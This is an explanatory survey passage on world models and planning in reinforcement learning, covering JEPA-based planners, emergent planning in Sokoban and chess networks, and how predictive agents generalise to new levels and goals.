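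### LeWorldModel and the Super Mario test

MuZero and Dreamer both learn from rewards, so their models and values are specific to one task. A more general approach is to learn only how the world responds to actions, and give the program a goal later. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a design the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts a compact description of the next image instead of the image itself.

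LeWorldModel has an encoder, which turns each image into a description made of 192 numbers, and a predictor, which uses that description and an action to predict the description of the next image. If the model were trained on prediction alone, the encoder could give every image the same description, which would make the predictions always right but useless. A second term in the training objective prevents this by making the descriptions spread out in a bell curve. The model can train in a few hours on one graphics processor.

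To plan, the program receives a picture of the goal and encodes it as z(goal). It then looks for a series of H actions that makes

‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖²

as small as possible, where ẑ(H) is the predicted description after the last action. It starts with random series of actions, keeps the best, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. This takes less than a second. The program carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again from the new image.

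Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four tasks: pushing a block into place, moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching a position with a two-jointed arm, and walking between two rooms. It beat two earlier JEPA models at block-pushing and reaching, but did worse than both in the two rooms, the simplest task. The model had learned some physics, since its prediction error jumped when an object suddenly moved to another place but did not rise significantly when the object changed color. Maes and colleagues write that planning is still limited to short horizons.

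In a hobby project, *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames from 280 runs through the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. In games it hadn't trained on, its five-step forecasts were better than those of strong simple methods, such as predicting that nothing will change, which is hard to beat because neighboring frames look so similar. Given a picture of a nearby place as its goal, the program brought Mario to within two pixels of the target in one case and five in another.

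When the goal was farther into the level, Mario couldn't reliably get over the first major obstacle. In Bai's words, the model "had learned to predict the game" but not how to make progress through it.

Compounding error is probably only part of the reason. LeWorldModel also scores a predicted state only by how closely its description matches that of the goal picture. This works when the goal is a few steps away, but when it is a whole screen away, none of the reachable states may look much like it, and the closest match may not be on the way there. The description also includes things unrelated to progress, such as enemies and the timer. MuZero and Dreamer handle distant goals with a learned value, which can be higher in front of the right pipe even if the screen looks nothing like the end of the level. Mario got farther with a series of intermediate goal pictures, but somebody had to do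 part of the planning by choosing them.

A program with a good model can still perform badly because of how it scores its plans. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that these planners score the end of a plan but carry out only the beginning. A plan that wastes five steps and then hurries may score as well as one that sets off at once, so a program that repeatedly replans could keep wasting time. The policy that switched a fan on and off forever had much the same fault. Scoring each plan at the point where the program stops to replan fixed the problem in the block-pushing and two-room tasks.

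Short tasks of this kind are now nearly solved. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on the same four tasks. Like *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), the method predicts the result of a whole series of actions directly, without feeding each prediction into the next. Its success rate fell to about 74% in a new test where conditions changed in ways the model hadn't been trained for.

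Longer tasks remain much harder, although there has been progress on them too. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. One proposes places the program could reach from where it is, and the other finds the actions to get there. This did 135% better than planning with a single model, especially on long tasks in unfamiliar layouts. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model both to suggest actions and to predict their results, so it can act directly or plan by comparing its suggestions. On long tasks it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPA models.

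## Can a network with no search routine learn to look ahead?

MuZero and Dreamer predict the future using a model that their designers built into them. A network can also learn to work out future moves without being given a model or a search routine. Researchers have found this in Sokoban and chess by reading and altering the numbers inside the networks, since watching a game can't show whether a player looked ahead.

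### A Sokoban network that plans

In Sokoban, one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a quick reward, but it may block the only way to another target.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. It learned by trial and error, without a model of the game, and it wasn't trained to predict the next board. For each square of the board, the network keeps a set of numbers, which it updates using the numbers for the neighboring squares. It runs its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine steps of computation, and carries its numbers over to the next move. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the DRC doesn't need this memory to know the current state, but it can use it to continue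 a calculation.

The table shows how many new levels of ordinary difficulty several networks solved after a billion steps of training. Some of the networks had a structure that imitates a planning method.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 96% |
| Simpler image network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 84% |
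| LSTM without a grid of squares | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of possible moves | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value updates | 56% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the planning networks. I2A's earlier reported result was 90%, with a different training setup, and VIN was meant for simpler route-finding problems. Still, the DRC didn't need a ready-made planning method.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and play better when it has more time. The DRC did well on all three. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten turns at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A.

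Real search still helped on the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading and changing the plan

A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. One probe took the 32 numbers that a DRC layer stores for a square and predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the player would next step onto the square.

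Each probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a level. The same kind of probe did much worse when it received the board itself, so the DRC must have computed most of the information.

The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first led a box along an obvious route that didn't work, then switched to a longer one that did. In another, they switched a box to a different target. When the player had to stand still for five turns, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely, although the player had seen nothing new.

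To test whether the plan affected the moves or was only a by-product, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. The DRC normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to its numbers at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the player then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, or pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size worked only 4% to 34% of the time.

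These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC on hard ones. Their probe predicted box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the plan changed the next push as intended about half the time. The edits tended to fail when the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if at least one worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

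The DRC also sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes anything. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They then trained the network with an option to stand still, which was penalized slightly less than walking. The network stood still in place of some of its circling, and the total number of wasted steps stayed the same. The circles therefore seem to give the DRC, which does a fixed amount of computation per move, more time to plan before it pushes.

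Extra time helps most in levels where an early mistake is fatal. In the levels that the DRC could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have that time. With more than 16 extra steps, though, the success rate dropped slightly.

### How the plan grows

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out much of the mechanism. The DRC has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means something like "a box here will go right". Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

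Suppose a box has to move five squares to the right. In simplified form, the plan grows like this:

```
Square         1     2     3     4     5     6
              box                          target
Start          →     .     .     .     →
Next step      →     →     .     →     →
Next step      →     →     →     →     →
```

The network first marks a push next to the box and another next to the target. It then extends the route forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts meet. Each part turns only when it can't continue straight.

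If the route runs into a wall, the number there becomes negative. The weights that extend routes also carry this negative number back along the route, which erases the route so that another can replace it. When two routes for the same box compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

The weights that extend a route to the right encode what a push to the right does to a box, so the network learned part of a model of the game even though it was trained without one. The researchers improved the network by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. It then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

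It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not produce several complete plans, score them and pick the best. They couldn't find a score for each plan, and extra time didn't help more in levels where a standard search program has to examine more positions. The mechanism they found later fits that view fairly well, because it compares pieces of routes as they grow. The network usually picks a shorter route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and it doesn't seem to calculate the length.

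The DRC's design also suits the task unusually well. Its numbers form a grid like the board, and a Sokoban box stays where it is until the player pushes it. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it's still unclear whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

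A chess player can't just plan a route across the board, because the opponent moves too. Leela Chess Zero normally uses its network to guide a search, but the network can also choose a move without one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. It is a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, and it keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares.

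They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The network receives only the first position and has to output the knight move.

If the network looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the board that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its numbers for one square with those from the altered board. Replacing the numbers for the third ply's destination, h4 in this example, had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, the average effect would lower a 50% probability for the right first move to 13%. Replacing the numbers for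 the most important unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third ply's destination square back to the first ply's. The network has about 1.5 million connections between squares. Cutting just this one would reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, a probe could read with 92% accuracy the best move two turns ahead, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. This result applies to puzzles where the network finds a single best line. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they favored positions where it would have to when selecting puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and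 the results were weaker in the other puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The probe still did better than chance on the seventh, but its accuracy was low, so the seventh ply seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also tested positions with two good moves. Disturbing the network's numbers for the third ply of the line starting with one move often made it more likely to choose the other move, as expected if the network compares the two lines.

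It is unclear what role the opponent's replies play in the network's choices. A minimax search depends on the reply, but in both studies, disturbing the network's numbers for the reply's square had little direct effect. Cruz's probes could detect the replies in the network, so it may use them indirectly. It may also need them less in these puzzles, where the reply is often obvious. Cruz concludes that the tests can't determine whether the network is planning or matching very sophisticated patterns.

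### Winning moves that later layers discard

Even if the network finds the winning move, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The table gives the playing strength at several points:

| Layers used | 0 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
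| Elo | 351 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

The last few layers add most of the strength. Similarly, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that raising a chess network's skill setting shifts the work to deeper layers, although the weights stay the same. This could reflect longer calculation or better judgment in the deeper layers.

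In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In about two thirds, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

The network still looked ahead on these puzzles, where the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar, though somewhat weaker, results. The later layers seem to shift the network toward safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong when a sacrifice wins. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the numbers in the second-to-last layer to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

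In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so a one-ply search comparing those estimates would have rejected the wrong move. The search used to produce Leela's training examples also favored the right move, giving it an average of 93% of the visits. The network's error therefore can't be due to a training method that rewards safe moves in these positions. More likely, positions like these were so rare in training that the network applied a pattern that works elsewhere.

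### Learning chess from Stockfish

Leela's network learned from its own searches. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained a transformer to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from ten million games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

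The network receives a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest prediction. Like the table of Q(s, a) values in noughts and crosses, the network predicts results without computing the next board.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against humans | Puzzles solved |
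|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 2,054 | | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 2,156 | | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 2,299 | 2,895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 2,713 | | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The largest network solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations per move. But the network was 412 Elo points behind its teacher in the tournament, so it should win only about 9% of the available points in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

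They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with two or four layers solved about half of the puzzles at best, while one with 16 layers solved 81%. Going to 32 layers didn't help. A network that calculates step by step would need many layers, but so would one that recognizes complicated patterns. The researchers didn't look inside their network to find out which it was doing.

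The rating of 2,895 against humans is nearly 600 points higher than the rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. People and bots on Lichess mostly play within their own groups, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

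### Two failures and what would cure them

The network cannot detect repetition because it receives the current board, castling rights and a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, but no earlier positions. It may therefore draw a winning game by repeating a position for the third time. This is a failure of memory, because the state in chess includes the missing history. The researchers added a check that lowers a move's estimated winning chance to 50% if the move would cause the third repetition.

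That fixes only the last step. An opponent may be able to force a repetition several moves ahead, and the program needs both a record of past positions and some look-ahead to anticipate it. Search alone wouldn't help, because without that record it can't identify positions that occurred earlier in the game.

The other failure appears when the network is winning easily. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that takes five. The longer line would also win, but the network makes a new choice every turn, and several moves may have practically the same estimate of 100%. It can switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any, much like the policy that kept switching the fan on and off. The longer the game lasts, the more chances it has to make a mistake.

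Search would fix this, because the program could find the shortest forced mate again on every turn and wouldn't have to store its plan. Memory would help only if the network had worked out a plan to store.

Better training values might also stop the drifting, without memory or search. Stockfish reports how many moves a forced mate takes, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all forced mates to 100%. If they had reduced the value by 1% for each move, a mate in three would be worth about 97% and a mate in five about 95%. The network would still have to learn to tell them apart, but its training would favor the faster one. The drifting therefore doesn't show that reactive players can't finish games.

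The researchers used a simpler remedy for games on Lichess. When the five best moves all have an estimated winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, Stockfish picks one of them. The network's rating of 2,895 therefore reflects a little help from search in positions where it was already winning.

### Does the word "grandmaster" fit?

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network's play against humans as grandmaster level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the same term for a newer Leela network, which played without search and won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. That is a good result, but grandmasters are normally rated around 2,500 or higher.

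Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because they think the stronger title "outruns the evidence". Ratings on Lichess tend to be well above those from ordinary tournaments. The games there were also blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, and this favors a player that needs almost no time to choose a good move. Nobody had tested these networks in slow games, where a human opponent has time to calculate.

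Networks of this type are strong when paired with search. *Chessformer* (2026) presents one with 191 million parameters and reports that versions of Leela using this design won several top computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to make the newer Leela network play better without search. It had learned to imitate the results of searches, which isn't quite the same as learning to win without one. They had it play against itself without search and trained it on the outcomes, while discouraging it from abandoning moves the original network had considered promising. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. One of the best versions gained about 17 Elo points, but this small gain may be partly luck, since the researchers tested many versions.

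The original network's results also show how its play gets worse as the required calculation gets longer:

| Forced mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the original network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Estimated success on the first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83% | 75% |

The second row allows for longer mates offering more chances to go wrong. After the right first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If that is about as difficult as the other mates in four, the network gets the first move right in 58.0/77.2, or about 75%, of mates in five. So the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets further away, although the network still usually finds it.

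But puzzles are an unreliable measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any of the others, but lost about 258 Elo points and scored only 22% against the original. This also matters for the studies of Leela's internal look-ahead, because nearly all their evidence comes from puzzles. Many positions in an ordinary game have no forced win to find, and the network may handle most of those without looking ahead.

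### What is still reactive about these networks?

If a reactive player is one that doesn't work out what its moves lead to, the DRC isn't reactive. It represents the route the boxes will take, corrects that route when it fails, and acts differently when someone edits the representation. Leela's network does something similar in at least some positions. The results from Ruoss and colleagues' transformer aren't enough to tell whether it also looks ahead.

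Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. A definition based on behavior should include that network, but it would also have to include a complete table of a planner's moves. The probes and edits matter because they can distinguish a network that computes part of the future from one that only stores good answers.

"Reactive" still usefully describes how the program around the network works. Leela's network, used alone, goes through its 15 layers once and outputs a move. If it gets the same position again, it repeats the calculation and any mistake in it. The DRC can improve its plan by waiting a few turns, but the improvement soon stops. A search can continue for as long as it has time, and in chess it works with exact positions. A network's internal look-ahead has no such guarantee. It works only as far as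 training happened to make it work, and later layers may still override its result.

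## Do predictive players cope better with new levels and new goals?

Experiments in simple mazes suggest that predictive players adapt better to change. If a prize moves to another part of a maze, a player with a correct map can work out a new route at once, while a player that relies on stored values may keep walking to the old place for many games. This advantage can shrink or disappear when a program's learned values, or its learned model, fit only the situations it trained on.

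### New positions, levels and goals

A *new position* is one that never came up in training, though the game is otherwise the same. New positions arise in nearly every game of chess, and reactive players can handle them, as the puzzle results of Ruoss and colleagues' network show.

A *new level* has a different layout but the same rules and kind of scoring. A *new goal* keeps the rules but changes what earns points. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) call success at the first procedural generalization and success at the second task generalization. The distinction isn't sharp, since they count a goal that moves to a new place as a new level. A game with unknown rules would be harder than either.

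### When the prize moves

Take a corridor of five squares with a prize at each end. The player starts in the middle and can't turn back once it has set off:

```
  1      2      3      4      5
 coin         start          gem
```

The coin is worth half a point and the gem one point. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.45.

Now someone moves the gem to square 1, next to the coin. A player with stored values still has 0.9 for right and 0.45 for left, so it walks right and finds nothing. As in DQN's training, the change affects the value of the first move only gradually. If each update moves a value a tenth of the way toward its target, the player goes right 17 times before the value for right falls below the value for left.

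A player with a map of the corridor computes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for left and 0 for right, so it goes left in the first game. It also needs to know where the gem is, which the map alone doesn't show.

In the next test, the gem is back but the passage between squares 4 and 5 is closed, so a player who goes right gets nothing. The best choice is now the coin on the left. The player with stored values again makes 17 mistakes, and a player with an updated map makes none.

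In 1993, Peter Dayan described a method between these two, the *successor representation*. The player stores how much it expects to visit each square in the future, with later visits counting for less. It then computes

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′),

where M is the discounted number of visits to square s′ after move a, and r is the number of points for reaching that square. (Dayan's formula, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives it, has one row of M for each state instead of each move.) In the corridor, the row for "right" has 1 for square 4 and 0.9 for square 5. The row for "left" has 1 for square 2 and 0.9 for square 1.

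When the gem moves, only r changes, so the player multiplies again and gets the right answer. When the passage closes, M still has 0.9 for square 5, and the player has to correct it through experience:

| Player | Mistakes after the gem moves | Mistakes after the passage closes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 17 | 17 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 17 |
| Model | 0 | 0 |

A derivation in *Reward Bases* shows why closed passages cause so much trouble. If T holds the probability of going from each state to each other state in one move, then

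M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I counts the current state. Closing one passage changes only a few numbers in T. But T appears in every later term, so the change can affect M for every square from which the player used to reach that passage.

M also depends on the player's old habits. Suppose the path forked after square 4, leading to squares 5 and 6, and the player had always gone to 5. M would then have 0 for square 6. If the gem moved there, the player would assign no value to going right, although it could easily reach the gem. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) lists this among the method's main limitations.

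People show a similar pattern. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people adapted more readily to changed rewards than to changes in where their choices led. This would make sense if they partly relied on stored predictions of this kind.

### Old values can mislead a correct model

The player with the map had an easy job because it could follow both routes to the end. In a larger game, the search stops before the end and estimates the rest from stored values, which may be out of date.

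Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested AlphaZero in mazes of 8 × 8 squares, each crossed by two walls with one gap in each wall. They trained the network on one layout, moved the gaps, and gave the search an exact model of the new maze. When both gaps had switched sides, standard AlphaZero did very badly, even with fairly large searches.

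The network still gave high values to the squares near the old gaps. Walking into a wall carried no penalty, so the search kept examining sequences of moves in which the player bumped into the wall where a gap had been. The discount factor lowered the value of such a sequence by only 5% per bump, so it took 14 bumps to halve it.

Tamassia and Böhmer fixed this by changing the search in three ways. The new version drops the exploration bonus, keeps its tree from one move to the next, and rejects any line of moves that returns to a square it has already visited. Dropping the bonus helps in an unfamiliar maze because the search goes deeper and detects sooner that the old route is blocked. The new version played almost perfectly in every layout, even with small searches. Without the rule against returning to a square, it scored close to zero in the two reversed mazes.

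### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

The best-known tests of whether planning helps with new situations used MuZero, which searches with a learned model. Anand and colleagues compared it with a Q-learning program that had the same network design but no model or search. They used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their own levels. Both programs trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. Possible scores range from 0 to 1.

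| Program | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also trained to predict future rewards and values | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future internal states | 0.64 |

MuZero clearly did better than plain Q-learning, but the second program got nearly two thirds of that improvement by learning to predict, without using its predictions to plan. Learning to predict apparently gave the network a better description of the game, which also helped it react. The extra training in the last row made little difference when the programs had only ten levels to learn from, but helped a lot with 100 or more.

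To test new tasks, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does things like picking up or pushing an object. The table shows how often each program succeeded:

| Training | Tested on | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | The same tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| 10 tasks | New tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 45 tasks | The same tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| 45 tasks | New tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% |

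MuZero did better on new tasks too, but still failed most of the time. The comparison didn't include a Q-learning program that also learned to predict, so we can't tell how much of MuZero's lead came from planning. Training the network to reconstruct images, which had helped in Procgen, made almost no difference here.

Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model was accurate mainly for the kinds of movement that the training tasks required. The program also had to work out what the new task was, like a player in the corridor who has a map but doesn't know where the gem has gone. After further practice on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% in the version with ten training tasks, against 80.1% for Q-learning. Q-learning was slightly ahead in the version with 45.

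In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied the different ways MuZero uses search separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and three tasks with simulated bodies. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Where the program uses deep search | Median strength |
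|---|---|
| Nowhere; one-step look-ahead in training only | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To set the targets that the network learns from | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose moves in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from training, as with Dreamer. Search during the test helped much only in Go and in a task where a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. Limiting the search to two steps during training made little difference in most tasks and still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

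Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then tested it on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model improved its scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the game's exact rules helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but the scores still leveled off far below those of a program trained on the new mazes.

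The values were again part of the problem. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead and picking the move with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy. The policy rarely chose most of the available moves, so the network had learned little about where they led. Hamrick and colleagues describe a puzzle for the argument in favor of planning. Search can't make up for values and a policy that don't carry over to new levels, but the program may not need search if they do.

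### A planner that does not need old values

A planner can avoid this puzzle if it doesn't use a policy or values from the old levels. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one such planner, PLDM, in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. PLDM works much like LeWorldModel and scores a plan by how close its predicted result comes to the goal. They compared it with five model-free methods that learn from the same recordings.

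In the main test of new levels, each method learned from recordings of random actions in 5 to 40 mazes and then had to reach goals in unfamiliar ones. PLDM succeeded even after training on only five mazes. The other methods did much worse, and their results fell further the more the new mazes differed from the training mazes. These methods could learn the task itself, since every method reached 100% when it trained and played in a single fixed maze.

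PLDM also adapted to a new goal without more training. Sobal and colleagues put it in a room with a chaser and reversed the sign of its score, so that it looked for actions that took it away from the chaser instead of toward it. PLDM escaped more reliably than HILP, the only model-free method in the study that could attempt this task, since the other four can only aim to reach a place.

The model-free methods were better in familiar conditions. With plenty of good recordings from two connected rooms, they reached the goal 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 80% for PLDM. When no recording passed through the door between the rooms, PLDM fell to 34%, while HILP succeeded every time. HILP learns a description of the game in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, which apparently let it connect the rooms without planning. PLDM was about 100 times slower.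 The study included only simple navigation tasks.

In these results, planning during play made a large difference on new levels, which partly contradicts the earlier conclusion. A likely reason is that PLDM compares its predictions directly with the goal, while MuZero scores them with values it learned in the old mazes. PLDM also benefited from training on random actions, which show what happens when a player does many different things in many different places.

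### How many goals make a model worthwhile?

A model can help when there are many goals because the same experience is useful for all of them. If a player learns that a door leads to the cellar, it can use that knowledge for any goal that involves the cellar. An expert's demonstration shows only what to do for the expert's own goal, so an imitator with 1,000 demonstrations spread evenly over 100 goals has only ten for each.

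*World Action Planner* (2026) proves that after K practice games, a planner that explores for itself can get within an amount roughly proportional to 1/√K of the best result on every task, however many tasks there are. It also proves that, in the worst case, an imitator's shortfall grows with the number of tasks until it reaches its maximum.

But the planner comes out ahead only when the number of tasks is greater than about

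H⁴ × S × A / ε,

where H is the number of steps in a game, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the shortfall that the designer will accept. For a ten-step game with 100 states, four actions and a shortfall of 0.1, this gives 40 million tasks, apart from a constant factor. The theorem explains why a model should eventually win, but it's too crude to predict when that will happen in practice. The planner also needs some way to score a task that it has never seen.

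### Models that learn the expert's habits

The theorem assumes that the planner chooses its own practice, but many world models learn from recordings of skilled players, who try only a small part of what is possible. If every recording of the corridor shows the player walking right, a model can predict the recordings perfectly by always predicting that the player's next square is the one to the right. It will then make the same prediction when a planner uses it to evaluate walking left.

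Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found signs of this in current world models. In one task, a player has to push a T-shaped block into place, so in the expert recordings it almost always moves toward the block when it is far away. The researchers gave the model a different action in the same situation. Changing the action affected the model's prediction less where the experts nearly always did the same thing.

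They then made eight new tasks by changing the goals of four common ones. In one, the player must avoid the block instead of pushing it. The new tasks use only familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that are rare in the recordings. Every kind of world model they tested, including LeWorldModel, had trouble with some of these tasks.

Poor vision was only part of the cause. When the researchers gave simpler models the exact state instead of an image, planning worked at least as well as before on tasks that involved only moving through open space. On tasks that required touching or pushing objects, success fell and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

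Better predictions didn't always lead to better plans. In a two-room task with a new goal, the image-based models' prediction errors fell, but their plans also succeeded less often. Their descriptions of the rooms may have made it hard to tell which positions were really closer to the goal.

A model doesn't always need to see every combination. If the player's next position depends only on its current position and its action, a model that has learned this can predict the player's movement wherever the block is. Nam and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the model to have learned what each part of the prediction depends on. Learning this is hardest when objects touch, because the effect of an action then depends on the positions of several objects at once.

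### Must a player with many goals have a model?

A reactive player can also take the goal as an input. If it can see the gem and has practiced with gems at both ends of the corridor, the rule "walk toward the gem" works without relearning. Could such a player handle a huge range of goals without ever learning how its world works?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a player can't do well at a wide enough range of goals without having learned a predictive model of its world. The proof applies when the player sees the whole state, there are finitely many states, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, such as going to the kitchen and then the hall, and its *depth* is the number of things in the series. A goal can also offer several such series as alternatives. The player has a failure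 rate of at most δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a player achieves this for every goal up to depth n, where n is at least 2. Then anyone who can watch its choices can work out the probability P of any transition in the game with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. So the choices at depth 11 only show that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.74, while those at depth 101 narrow it to between 0.43 and 0.57.

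The proof has the player choose between two bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the player has to pull it ten times. The player's first action shows whether it is betting that the door will open at most r times or more than r times. The "at most" bet wins 35% of the time for r = 6 and 62% for r = 7, so a good player switches to it when r reaches 7. An observer who sees the switch can estimate the probability as 7/10 without looking inside the player.

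The player might still treat a rare transition as impossible, because at depth 101 its estimate of a 1% probability can be off by as much as 1.5 percentage points.

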